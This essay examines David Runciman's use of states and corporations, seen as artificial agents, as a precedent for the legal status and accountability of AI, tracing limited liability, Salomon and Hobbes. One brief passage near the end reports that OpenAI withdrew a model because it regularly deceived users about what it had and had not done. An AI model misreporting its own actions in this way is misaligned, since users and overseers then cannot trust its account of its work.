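# David Runciman on corporations as a precedent for the legal status of AI

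## How the law came to treat corporations as persons

David Runciman is a British historian of political thought who has studied throughout his career how a state or a corporation can act, own things and owe money when it is not a human being. His first book on the subject, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), dealt with English writers of the early twentieth century who argued that groups other than the state have a personality too. He and the medieval historian Magnus Ryan then edited Maitland's *State, Trust and Corporation* (2003), essays by the legal historian F. W. Maitland (1850–1906) on how English law had let groups hold property and outlive the people in them. In 2017 Runciman gave a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *The Handover* (2023), which he wrote for general readers and published as Professor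 of Politics at Cambridge, argues that states and corporations are artificial agents, human-made things that can act, and that people were building them centuries before AI.

### Persons, members and debts

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Besides human beings, this includes business corporations, temples in India and a river in New Zealand, as Chesterman (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*. He points out that an entity either is a legal person or is not, but that the rights and duties of legal persons vary a good deal. For example, courts can convict a corporation of a crime, but it has no right against self-incrimination, even in the United States, which gives corporations more constitutional protection than most countries do.

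The members of a corporation are the people or bodies that make it up, usually its shareholders. Separate personality is the rule that a corporation's property, debts and acts are its own and not its members'. The rule can hurt members as well as help them. In his leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court case *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption cited a 1925 case in which a man owned and controlled an entire company. The man had no insurable interest in the company's property because it was not his, even though he stood to suffer if it was destroyed.

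Limited liability is the rule that members can lose what they invested in a corporation but do not owe its remaining debts. A corporation can have separate personality without its members having limited liability. The debts then belong to the corporation, but the law can still make its members answer for them. The law often makes one person answer for another's debt, as a guarantor does for a borrower.

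The *Joint Stock Banks Act 1844* made a chartered bank a separate legal person but left its shareholders personally liable for its debts. A bank with a charter under the Act was a corporation with its own name, seal and land, and a shareholder could sue it as a stranger could. Another clause kept the shareholders liable for all its dealings "as fully as if the said Company were not incorporated". A creditor who won in court had to go after the bank's property first. If that fell short, he could pursue any current shareholder, and after that people who had held shares when the claim arose, for up to three years after they left. A shareholder who had to pay could recover the money from the bank or, failing that, from the other shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

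### From royal charter to registration

For centuries an English corporation needed a grant from the Crown or Parliament. According to the Insolvency Service's *Part 2 History of Companies in the British isles* (2011), medieval kings issued charters to bodies that were legally distinct from their members and would outlive them, and the Crown began to do the same for trading companies late in the sixteenth century. The East India Company's charter of 1600 made it "one body corporate and politic" but did not specify what shareholders would owe if the company failed. Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, argues that this question hardly arose because the company at first raised nearly all its money from shareholders and borrowed little, and because creditors had no procedure for dissolving an insolvent corporation. He traces separate personality to the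 Middle Ages but argues that limited liability became a distinct idea only around 1800.

Charters were expensive, and promoters who could not get one often drew up a private contract, called a deed of settlement, and sold shares under it. The law treated such a company as a partnership, so its members had unlimited liability for its debts. In 1720, during the speculation around the South Sea Company, Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which outlawed companies that passed themselves off as corporations. It repealed the ban in 1825.

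The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 set up a Registrar and let promoters create a corporation by registering it, without a charter or a private Act of Parliament. Members' liability for the company's debts did not change. The Insolvency Service describes the new companies as corporations that the law still treated like partnerships when it came to debt. A companion Act of the same year gave creditors, for the first time, a way to wind up an insolvent company in order to collect from its shareholders.

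Eleven years later, the *Limited Liability Act* of 14 August 1855 let members of registered companies other than insurers limit what they owed to whatever they had not yet paid on their shares. Companies then commonly sold a share for part of its face value and called for the rest later, so someone who had paid £60 on a £100 share still owed £40 if the company collapsed.

Parliament revised the scheme in the *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*. Seven people could now sign a memorandum of association, register it and become a corporation "with or without Limited Liability". If they chose limited liability, they had to warn the public by making "Limited" the last word of the company's name. The company had to display that name outside every office and on its bills and invoices. An officer who issued a bill of exchange without the name became personally liable for the amount if the company did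 not pay.

### Salomon's boots

The Acts did not say whether a company's members could be members in name only. Aron Salomon had been in the boot trade for over thirty years. In 1892, when his sons were pressing him for a share of the business, he sold it to a new company. The law still required seven members, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons became its members. Salomon held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company bought the business for over £39,000, a price that one of the judges thought extravagant. It paid £10,000 of this in debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets. Salomon was therefore in effect the company's owner, and also a creditor who ranked ahead of its suppliers.

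Strikes and a slump in the boot trade followed, and the company failed within about a year. A Mr Broderip, who had lent £5,000 on the security of the debentures, had first claim on the assets. Repaying him left about £1,055, which Salomon claimed under the same debentures. If Salomon succeeded, the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733, would get nothing.

The trial judge held that the company was Salomon's agent, so he had to cover its debts, and the Court of Appeal reached the same result for different reasons. The House of Lords reversed them in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* in November 1896 (the case is dated 1897, when the law reports printed it). Lord Halsbury thought the lower courts had contradicted themselves, because the company had to exist to be Salomon's agent, and if it existed, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon. The statute required seven shareholders with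 a share each, and Halsbury would not add a requirement that they be independent of one another. Lord Macnaghten said, "The company is at law a different person altogether from the subscribers."

*Salomon* extended the reach of the rules. A form that Parliament had offered to associations of investors now protected a single trader whose six relatives made up the required number of shareholders. Lord Herschell accepted that Parliament may never have had such a company in mind. But he told creditors that nobody had to do business with a limited company, and that anyone who was worried could inspect the register of shareholders first. This is a fair reply to a leather merchant who sold on credit, but not to a pedestrian run over by the company's cart, who never chose to deal with the company.

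### Who pays for a million pounds of harm

Suppose ten shareholders invest £20,000 each in a corporation. That £200,000 is its only asset, and it has no insurance and no debts. It then injures several people, and a court orders it to pay them £1 million.

Because of separate personality, the corporation owes the £1 million. It pays the victims its £200,000 and has nothing left. Because of limited liability, each shareholder loses £20,000 and owes no more. The victims bear the other £800,000 themselves.

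A different liability rule would shift that loss, and the corporation would still be a separate person. Harris documents several rules that legislatures and companies used, and the same figures can be applied to each, assuming the shareholders can pay.

| Rule | Where it applied | Each shareholder loses | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, shares fully paid | The normal rule today | £20,000 | £800,000 |
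| Limited liability, £10,000 still unpaid on each holding | Common in Victorian Britain | £30,000 | £700,000 |
| Double liability: members owe their investment again | New York manufacturers from 1811, US national banks from 1863 | £40,000 | £600,000 |
| Unlimited liability | English banks under the 1844 Act | £100,000 on average | Nothing |

The usual reason given for settling on the top row is that it encourages investment. *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) says that owners who could lose everything would put money only into businesses they could control, so companies stayed small until the law capped the risk. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1967 that nobody with money would hold small stakes in many companies if every share put their whole fortune at risk.

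The history fits this less well than one would expect. The English and Dutch East India Companies each had thousands of shareholders and an active market in their shares, although limited liability was not a recognised feature of either. Massachusetts's textile industry kept pace with New York's, although Massachusetts gave its manufacturers limited liability about two decades later. California held shareholders liable for a proportionate part of company debts until 1931 and still outgrew most other states. In Britain, on Harris's figures, companies had on average called up only 70 per cent of their share capital as late as 1897, and the top row of the table became the general rule only in the twentieth century. Harris admits that the careful econometric work remains to be done. His cases show that big companies with traded shares can exist under other rules, but not whether limited liability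 made such companies cheaper to finance.

### When courts look behind the corporation

The main exception to *Salomon* is piercing the corporate veil, in which a court disregards a corporation's separate personality and treats it and its controller as one. English judges do this very rarely. Lord Sumption wrote in *Prest* that separate personality may be a fiction, but it is "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". Under his test, as the New Law Journal reported it at the time, a court may pierce the veil when a person deliberately evades an existing legal obligation, or deliberately frustrates its enforcement, by putting a company he controls in the way. The court may do so only to take away the advantage he gained.

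*Prest* did not meet the test. It was a divorce case in which a wife wanted seven properties that belonged to her husband's companies, and the UK Supreme Court ruled for her on a different ground, that the companies held the properties on trust for him. Eight years later, in *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), the same court doubted whether the principle was coherent. Landlords had leased empty buildings to shell companies with no assets, so that the shells would owe local property tax instead of the landlords. The shells then went into liquidation or were dissolved. The judges would not pierce the veil, since the tax accrued day by day and the landlords had not used the leases to escape a bill they already owed. They still let the councils' claims proceed, because on their reading of the tax statute the landlords had arguably remained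 the "owners" throughout.

This exception would not help the victims in the £1 million example, because the corporation incurred the debt itself and its ten shareholders had no earlier debt to hide. The victims would have a better chance against someone who took part in causing the harm. Lord Sumption distinguished piercing the veil from the ordinary rule that a controller can be liable, usually together with the company, for what he did as its agent or as a joint actor. That rule leaves the corporation's legal personality intact, but to use it the victims must find a human being (or another corporation) who did something wrong.

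### Fiction, grant or real group

Judges did all this without agreeing on what a corporation is. The philosopher John Dewey noted this in 1926 and thought theory had sometimes been a hindrance. Three answers have nonetheless dominated the debate.

According to the fiction theory, only human beings are really persons, and the law treats a corporation as if it were one because doing so is useful. On this view, a corporation has no mind, so when a court finds that a company knew or intended something, it is attributing to the company what some human being knew or intended.

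The concession theory holds that a corporation's personality is a grant from the state, which can attach conditions or refuse. This fits the age of charters and the compulsory "Limited" of 1856 well. It fits modern practice less well, since registration has become a formality and officials no longer ask whether a new company serves any public purpose. Chesterman thinks the fiction and concession theories amount to the same thing, and Maitland had already seen that if the personality is a fiction of the law, it is the ruler's to give. Still, someone could believe both that the state grants legal personality and that something real already existed to receive it.

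Otto von Gierke, the German legal historian whom Maitland translated for English readers, held that groups are real. He thought a guild or a town has a life and a will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create. 3:16 AM's *Maitland's State, Trust and Corporation* explains that Maitland was more interested in what lawyers had already done for groups than in whether groups were organisms. English law had given cities, guilds and universities a lasting existence as corporations, and had used the trust to keep property devoted to a purpose across generations.

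*Salomon* fits poorly with the real-group theory. One of the appeal judges had wanted a company to have seven members with minds and wills of their own, but the House of Lords rejected this requirement. A company controlled by one person was therefore as much a legal person as a university. The theory fits large organisations better, because they may have policies that no single member chose.

The choice between the theories matters most for candidates that are not groups of people. If legal personality is a fiction or a grant, a legislature can give it to a river, and Chesterman sees no obstacle in principle to giving it to an AI system. A follower of Gierke would first ask whether the river or the AI system had a will of its own.

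## What Runciman takes corporations to show about artificial agents

Runciman thinks states and corporations are defined by their ability to act in the world. In the introduction to *The Handover*, he asks whether the thing that makes them more than their members is a mind, a will or "simply a big, clunking fist", and he leaves the question open. His argument does not depend on whether a corporation has a will of its own. Something that can act without understanding anything may still do a great deal of good or harm, so people need a way to decide who answers for it.

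### Acting without thinking

A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. Runciman sees the same gap between action and thought in groups of people. He describes a management-training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river, using sheets of paper as islands. The team needs a plan and bodies to carry it out, and the same people supply both. In other cases, different people do the planning and the physical work. The migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied the strength but had no share in the decisions, while the architects could make decisions without physical risk to themselves. Runciman adds that company boards try to make sure they are not the ones sacrificed when someone has to be.

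In chapter 1 Runciman turns to the state, starting from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes compared the state to automata such as watches and called it an "Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than the natural men it protects. Runciman tries out several modern equivalents and finds an algorithm closer than a robot, because people can see and touch a robot but not the state. The giant made of tiny people at the front of *Leviathan* is only a picture. A recipe can't be eaten, but a cook who follows it produces food, and the state is likewise a procedure for producing safer and healthier people.

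Runciman moves on from this comparison, without quite rejecting it, to a bolder one, the historian George Dyson's suggestion that Hobbes had imagined something like a distributed brain. That would make the state an AI. Runciman rejects this because Hobbes never credited the state with any intelligence of its own and thought groups tended to be stupider than the people in them. Hobbes preferred monarchy, even though a king might be a fool, because the mechanism was supposed to work whoever was in charge.

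Runciman settles on the term "artificial agent". The state's decisions are recognisably human, he says, but their consequences are on a scale no human could manage alone. Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's minister for public expenditure, gives the example of social insurance, which can affect people's health for a century (*Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover*, 2023). Runciman uses the terms less strictly in conversation, calling democracy an algorithm and the state "just a bloody robot" in a November 2023 interview with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*).

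### The mask and the bridge

Hobbes called the state an artificial person. Runciman traces the word "person" to *persona*, which originally meant a kind of mask. In this older sense, a person is anything to which people attribute human-like qualities, whether or not it can think. An actor in a mask speaks but wants the audience to believe that the mask is speaking. Runciman says the actor and the mask together make up a creature that cannot be reduced to either.

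In *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, the historian Skinner (1999) finds a comic case in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where the tinker Snout plays a wall in a play put on by tradesmen. The audience can follow what the wall says without believing that a wall has a mind. Skinner also finds a source for Hobbes's theory in Roman commercial law, under which the owner of a ship or shop could be liable for what an appointed captain or manager did. Hobbes generalised this rule so that an action can belong to a person or thing that did not perform it and perhaps never could have.

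In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes uses the example of a bridge with an overseer. If the overseer hires masons to repair the bridge, he acts in its name, but the bridge cannot have appointed him. Hobbes says that his authority comes from the people who own or govern the bridge. Runciman calls the bridge a person by fiction, meaning a thing that people treat as acting although it cannot act or authorise anyone itself.

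The owner matters because Hobbes ties authority to responsibility. Whoever authorises an action is its "author", and owns it much as one owns goods. If the overseer makes a ruinous contract within his authority, blaming the bridge is pointless, and the owner cannot disown the contract. Hobbes thought, however, that a court could punish an artificial body, such as an assembly, "as farre-forth as it is capable". The court could dissolve the body or take away its charter, which he regarded as equivalent to a death sentence.

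Skinner and Runciman debated whether the state is the same kind of person as the bridge. Skinner had called the state a "purely artificial person", and Runciman replied in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) that the right term was "person by fiction". Both grouped the state with things that cannot authorise a representative, so the disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Runciman's term comes from Hobbes's remark that people can attribute actions "truly or by fiction". They do so truly when the party represented gave the authority, as a client does to a lawyer, and by fiction when that party could not have given it. Runciman also called the state "a person in the real world" in the same reply, so he did not mean that it is unreal.

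In *Making Up and Making Real*, Brito Vieira writes that Skinner has since come round to Runciman's view, which she also defends. Her account of Hobbes helps explain how a fiction can have real effects. People who believe that an agreement binds them to one another and to a ruler will act on that belief, and the state lasts as long as they keep doing so.

Fleming, in *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)*, accepts Runciman's conclusion but finds his argument inconsistent. Runciman takes every person in Hobbes to be a representative, yet he also counts the state as a person, even though the state is represented by the sovereign and does not represent anyone itself. Fleming would fix this by letting "person" cover both the representative and the represented. Another problem with the reading is that Hobbes says nobody can represent things like bridges before there is a civil government, yet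 the state can hardly have needed a government in order to come into being.

Corporations do not face this last problem, because a state already exists to charter or register them. A reader who thinks Runciman is wrong about Hobbes's state can still accept the bridge as a model of the corporation.

Fleming also takes the model further than Runciman's exchange with Skinner did, into a theory of how a state can be responsible without having a will. He points out that an actor can play Robin Hood well or badly even though Robin Hood has no wishes for the actor to get wrong. A state's responsibility depends instead on whether the people who speak for it had the authority to do so. On this basis, Fleming holds that the atrocities of Argentina's last military regime are attributable to Argentina, which can still be held responsible for them although the officers who acted in its name are gone.

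### Long life, impersonality and copying

Runciman thinks corporate bodies could be long-lived well before the modern era, since he counts the two-thousand-year-old Catholic Church as one. He thinks the most important new feature of modern states and corporations is that people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, but both are prosperous, and he infers that some blueprint must work in both places regardless of the people and conditions. Britain's Act of 1856, which let people form a company with seven signatures and an entry in a register, illustrates the idea well, though Runciman doesn't use it when setting out the idea.

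Runciman sees a danger in corporations' ability to copy themselves. In a passage quoted in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker review, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman compares corporations to machines that "self-replicate in ways that we can no longer regulate". He associates states with a different fear about technology, that of machines nobody knows how to switch off.

Runciman mostly admires the impersonality of these institutions. He told Lewis that presidents come and go, and that people are richer and safer because no individual can easily capture the machinery. He sees something similar in technology companies, which tend to start under a founder who breaks rules and end up under a conventional manager, as Apple did when Tim Cook followed Steve Jobs. He also thinks Silicon Valley overrates the founders' ideas. He estimates that the idea of selling books by post was about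 a hundred years old when Jeff Bezos took it up, and he thinks Bezos's brilliance lay in building a company.

Limited liability is another source of corporate strength in the account. Donohoe reports that it helps companies live long and grow very large by capping what owners can lose. The claim about size is less certain given Harris's history of large companies without limited liability.

The rule also changes accountability in Hobbes's scheme, though this is a point about the law and not one of Runciman's. Hobbes's subjects authorise the sovereign and so must accept whatever he does as their own act. Shareholders in an English bank under the 1844 Act were in a rather similar position. Shareholders in a limited company still choose its directors, but they do not have to accept the directors' acts as their own in the same way, so the company, a person by fiction, can answer for harm only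 up to the value of its own property.

### Whom to blame

People often worry that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its results, but Runciman thinks this is an old problem. In another passage that Lewis-Kraus quotes, he says that groups are not "any easier to see inside than other kinds of machines", even though they consist of people. He gave Lewis the example of a meeting that ends with the people there wondering how the decision was made. A court can question everyone who attended and read the minutes, and may still not find a person who decided. But it can hold a company to a contract without settling what happened in the meeting that approved it.

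Runciman thinks that if we say corporations are only people, so that whatever they do, "we" did, we may let them "off the hook" for decisions they take in our name. If war or overconsumption destroys the world, he writes, states and corporations will have done it, not really us. His point is that spreading blame over everyone leaves the organisation exactly as it was, though this can sound like an excuse for human beings.

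The opposite mistake is to look for a single culprit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Runciman discussed it with Lewis a couple of days later. OpenAI had begun as a research non-profit and later added a profit-making arm. Lewis explained that its six board members were there to guard the integrity of the product, not to maximise returns to shareholders. By Runciman's account, some of them thought Altman was too interested in making money and had to win over only one more colleague to remove him. Microsoft, one of the biggest investors, found out a minute beforehand. Runciman thought the explanation probably lay in how the company was set up, though commentators treated the event as a mystery about personalities. He said an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm in the machine or the brains of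 the people building it.

Within days, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the company took Altman back with a largely new board. OpenAI's structure had let its six-person board dismiss him, but the board could not make the dismissal last. Employees and investors without a vote on the board turned out to matter as much. The episode still supports Runciman's warning about looking for a single human decision-maker, since one man's choices don't explain what happened. It gives less support to the idea that formal rules settle the outcome.

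Sometimes, too, one person really is to blame. Lewis said that people would like to imagine Mark Zuckerberg turning a dial marked "racism" up and down on Facebook, when the real cause is a complicated system that nobody fully understands. Later in the same conversation she said that Elon Musk had more or less been that man at Twitter, where he changed the algorithm to give more prominence to people who paid him.

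Runciman thinks a person and a structure can both be blamed for the same act. In his example of nuclear war, if Donald Trump pressed the button, missiles would fly because a large bureaucracy exists to make sure they do. Runciman advised against electing Trump and also advised changing the infrastructure. Company law is compatible with this view, since a court can hold a company liable together with a director who took part in the wrong.

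### Rewiring corporations

If structure produces the harm, people can try to change the structure. When a member of the audience asked how, Runciman used climate change as an example. He told Lewis that 100 corporations were responsible for roughly 70 per cent of carbon emissions, a figure he also uses in the book, though he said he was not sure exactly how accurate it was. Most people find it hard even to put their recycling in the right bins, he said, and changing the habits of everyone alive is much harder. He said that rewiring 100 corporations is not hard in that way but is "just very, very political".

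The figure supports only part of that argument, even if it is right. Runciman said the corporations were more often indirectly than directly responsible. An oil company's indirect emissions would include the exhaust from its customers' cars. If the company stopped selling petrol, many of those customers would buy it from someone else, so reforming the companies and changing people's habits are not separate alternatives.

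Corporations still show where a government can exert control. A corporation has a registered name, a board and a tax bill, and legislatures have repeatedly rewritten the rules for corporations, including the rules on who pays their debts. Runciman agreed with Lewis that exerting such control would take public money and taxation. He also thinks states still have the upper hand when they choose to use it. When Facebook announced its own currency, Libra, the US Treasury stopped it.

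He takes the same approach to AI. When asked whether it was a force for good or bad, he said it was both, like the modern state, and that the balance depends on how people design the institutions that control it.

### Answers and decisions

Those institutions have to decide how much to hand over. Runciman separates machines that solve problems from machines that make decisions, and he puts the state in the second group. In a passage Lewis-Kraus quotes, he compares it to a set of dice, which may not give the right answer but will always give some answer. People in Hobbes's time badly needed some answer, because they were killing one another over questions that no argument could settle. But a decision binds people whether they like it or not, unlike a solution to a problem, which they can ignore.

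Lewis-Kraus says that one of Runciman's few prescriptions for AI is to keep this distinction in mind. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, reports the trade-off behind it. States could give AI systems more political power, which would produce "better answers" but "worse accountability", or they could give the public a larger part in decisions, which would do the reverse.

Unlike an AI system, a corporation can be held responsible for its decisions. In a sentence that Donohoe quotes, Runciman says the modern world depends on collective agencies that "take decisions and carry responsibility for those decisions". A company that signs a contract still owes the money after the director who signed it has resigned. If a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the system has no obligations to anyone, and a rejected applicant has to complain to the bank. On Runciman's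 approach, the bank could use the system to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, but people at the bank should make the decision, and the bank should answer for it. This approach concerns how to use AI and does not involve making the system a legal person.

Governments may have strong reasons to ignore the advice. Runciman described nuclear deterrence to Lewis as a game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. A state can do this by removing people from the process, since a machine will not hesitate to press the button. He thinks the arms race between China and the United States in AI weapons rests on this logic, and that China is investing heavily to signal that fewer people are involved on its side.

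## Where the comparison between corporations and AI breaks down

A state that takes people out of its nuclear command still consists of people, and Runciman accepts that this limits his comparison. In the introduction to *The Handover*, he writes that states and corporations have so far been unable to escape entirely "from their human origins and make-up", and he suspects that AI may change that.

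### Members and makers

Runciman likens Hobbes's state to Frankenstein's monster, except that the state's human parts are still alive and join in willingly. An AI system has no human parts. Engineers design it and it learns from what people have written, but nobody belongs to it as a shareholder belongs to a company.

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the people in a group determine what it does, whereas the people who build an AI system only influence what it does later. A company, for example, cannot sign a contract unless somebody signs for it. List compares developers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what they do as adults. Unlike parents, however, developers can test a system before releasing it, retrain it and charge for its use, so the analogy understates their responsibility.

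In Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, Steve Donoghue says the central flaw in the comparison is that states and corporations cannot exist apart from people, while AI increasingly exists independently of the people who create it. Runciman had already conceded the point about states and corporations. The claim about AI needs qualifying, and Runciman's own remarks on cloud computing help to do so. Data in "the cloud" sits on somebody else's machines, in buildings that use a great deal of energy. Most AI systems run in buildings like these. A system may work for hours without anyone's attention, but some company owns the machines and pays for the electricity, and a court can identify that company.

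The gap between thought and action also makes artificial agents harder to punish than humans. In Runciman's example, if he boards a plane without a valid ticket, the airline removes his body, and the mind that chose not to buy a ticket has to go with it. Prison relies on the same principle, but it has never worked on corporations. *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) quotes the eighteenth-century lawyer Edward Thurlow as saying that corporations have "neither bodies to be kicked, nor souls to be damned". Courts can still take a corporation's money and sometimes jail a director. An AI system owns nothing and has no directors, so neither penalty would work on it.

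### Switching off, copying and joining forces

Runciman sees a danger in states because nobody can switch them off, and in corporations because they can copy themselves beyond the reach of regulation. An AI system could pose both dangers. A developer can shut down a system on its own servers, but once it has published the system's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the system.

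Copying an AI system also differs from copying a corporation. Each company that registered under the Act of 1856 needed its own members, staff and capital, and Runciman says that no two corporations are ever identical. Copies of software are identical, so every copy of a faulty AI system starts out with the same fault, whereas a company with a careless safety procedure may have competitors with better ones.

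Runciman also writes that states, corporations and AI systems may have more in common with one another than with us, and he worries that they might begin to cooperate without considering human beings. He thinks an alliance between the power of the state and the power of the computer may already be forming. He told Lewis that if killer robots did kill everyone, it would be because people had lost control of "the political and economic machines that organize our world".

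This creates a difficulty for his remedy. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, Blake Smith takes Runciman to argue that states and corporations are both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it. Smith adds that both now use AI in ways that undermine people's freedom. The United States and China use it to watch their citizens, and companies such as Meta and Google supply states with data. Runciman expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI. Their rivalry may give each a reason to restrain the other, as when the US Treasury stopped Facebook's currency, but it offers less protection when a government wants data that a company wants to sell.

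An alliance of this kind would also weaken the precedent, because corporate law developed around organisations staffed by people. As a company hands first its purchasing and then its management to AI systems, it becomes less like the companies Parliament wrote the rules for.

### When an answer becomes an action

Runciman's discussion of the Iraq war, which Eagleton describes in the New Statesman, helps explain why he separates solving problems from making decisions. Whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction was a question with a correct answer, and the British public were right not to believe that he did. Runciman denies that the wider consequences of going to war reduce to questions of that sort. "Brexit, and war, are not jellybeans in a jar," he writes in a line quoted in a Merion West review, referring to the guessing game at which crowds do well.

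Lewis-Kraus objected in the New Yorker in 2023 that the line between answers and decisions is blurred. Suppose a bank's AI system scores loan applications, and a clerk with two hundred to get through approves every one that scores above 600. Formally, the system has only given answers, but the clerk hasn't really decided anything, and a rejected applicant can't ignore the score.

The AI agents of 2026 can act without the clerk. Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, assistants within ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being told to, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried one, it turned down a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule. A user can ignore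 a hotel recommendation, but loses the money if the assistant books a non-refundable room. Runciman's distinction therefore no longer describes what AI systems do.

It works better as a rule about who has to answer for the result. Newton had let the assistant act for him, so as far as the radio show was concerned, Newton had said no. In Hobbes's example, the assistant would be the overseer rather than the bridge, because it acts in someone else's name and within the authority that person gave it. The trouble is how much a user authorises at once. Hobbes's overseer had one bridge to maintain, but someone who connects an email account, a calendar and a bank card has authorised thousands of possible acts without considering most of them.

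Users also cannot always rely on an agent's own account of what it did. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on a different model, which OpenAI considers much better behaved.

### Appealing to the people inside

Lewis-Kraus also objects that people run corporations and states, and that others can appeal to those people. For example, a bank manager may listen to a borrower who has lost a job and allow another month to pay.

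The best reply in Runciman's work is that big institutions succeed largely because they don't depend on anyone's sympathy. He told Lewis that personal politics is "inefficient and corrupt and dangerous". A tax inspector who can be swayed by a sad story can also be swayed by a bribe. Runciman also warns that the more these institutions resemble us, the more we should watch for differences. For example, the person who answers a company's complaints line may be kind but have no power to change anything.

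This shows that appeals often fail, and that sometimes they ought to. But the people inside a corporation can still make a difference, because they can also refuse orders, strike or talk to the press. The Merion West reviewer complains that Runciman ignores civil disobedience and protest when he describes how organisations operate independently of the individuals in them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped to undo a decision of its board by threatening to leave. Lewis-Kraus is right that AI systems differ from corporations, because an AI system has no employees. The difference grows whenever a company gives an AI system the job of someone who might have refused. Anyone with a complaint then has to hope that the company still employs a person who can overrule the system.

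### "Artificial" and "we"

Eagleton's main conceptual complaint is that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective". The nearest thing to a definition in the opening of *The Handover* is the traditional description of automata as "made not born". But Eagleton's own quotations show that Runciman doesn't treat every group as artificial. In one of them, crowds "form and disperse naturally", like herds of animals or rainstorms. A crowd is therefore collective without being artificial. Nobody designed it, and it has no procedure for continuing after its members leave.

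"Made not born" is still broad enough to cover watches and poems as well as companies, and two things can both fit the definition without sharing anything that matters to a court. Runciman narrows it by defining states and corporations by their ability to act in the world. This answers Eagleton, but it limits the comparison with AI to what these agents do, so the comparison can't settle anything that depends on what they consist of.

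Eagleton also criticizes the word "we" in the book's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. He asks whether it includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. He calls what happened a "smash-and-grab" rather than a handover. Donoghue has a related doubt. He thinks power shaped states and profit shaped corporations, and that nobody created either to make lives safer and happier.

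In his introduction, Runciman lists colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash, and he grants that the benefits of growth spread widely but not equitably. In these passages he acknowledges the harm without saying who chose to run the risk. The East India Company had a charter from the English Crown, shareholders who expected a return and its own army, but the Indians it ruled had no say in its charter.

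The objection is stronger for AI, and Runciman's own argument helps explain why. He warns that blaming "us" excuses corporations in general, and saying that "we" built AI excuses its makers in the same way. A few companies build the most capable systems, and a person harmed by one may never have used it or wanted it to exist.

### Which corporation?

The political theorist Lea Ypi discussed the book with Runciman on his podcast in September 2023, including whether the modern state can be changed or controlled and whether it can be anything other than capitalist. If it can, today's states and corporations are only some of the possible forms, and it would be a mistake to treat them as fixed when comparing them with AI.

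Runciman's writing supports different views on whether we can choose better kinds of states and corporations. Eagleton quotes him as saying that the choice is between "an imperfect state or no state at all", which leaves little room for a better state. But the introduction to *The Handover* says that people will have to decide "what kind of artificiality we can live with", and he told Lewis that corporations can be rewired. The history of company law supports the second view. An English bank whose shareholders had unlimited liability was as much a corporation as Salomon's boot company, but its creditors were far better protected. Anyone who offers the corporation as a precedent for AI should therefore say which kind of corporation they mean.

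### What both kinds of agent can manage

In his paper, List defines an intentional agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. Companies and AI assistants both meet this definition. For example, a company may expect demand to grow, want higher profits and open a factory, and an AI assistant may register that Thursday afternoon is booked, aim to keep the diary free of clashes and turn down an invitation. List also suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware. Runciman does not go that far, since he rejects the idea that Hobbes's state was an AI.

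An agent needs more than beliefs and goals to be responsible for its choices. A dog has both, but we don't hold it legally responsible for what it does. List says a responsible agent must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It must have the information to make those judgements, and control over its choices.

List thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions with the help of compliance departments, ethics committees and the like. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures. Yet the legal proceedings that followed held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He thinks holding the company itself responsible might have made up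 the shortfall.

AI can produce a similar responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person or corporation can fairly be held responsible. List does not think the gap alone is a reason to blame the system. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which few people are to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. To be responsible, an AI system would have to meet the same conditions as a company. He sees no reason in principle why one could not, but he did not think that existing systems did.

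The condition about moral judgement is the hardest to meet. The philosopher Philip Pettit, List's co-author on earlier work, calls an organisation "conversable" if other people can give it moral reasons against what it does and get reasons in return. One might object that a company is conversable only because of the people in it, and an AI system has no people in it. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. They may, but someone still has to build the mechanism for an AI system and check that it works, whereas a company hires people who already have the ability.

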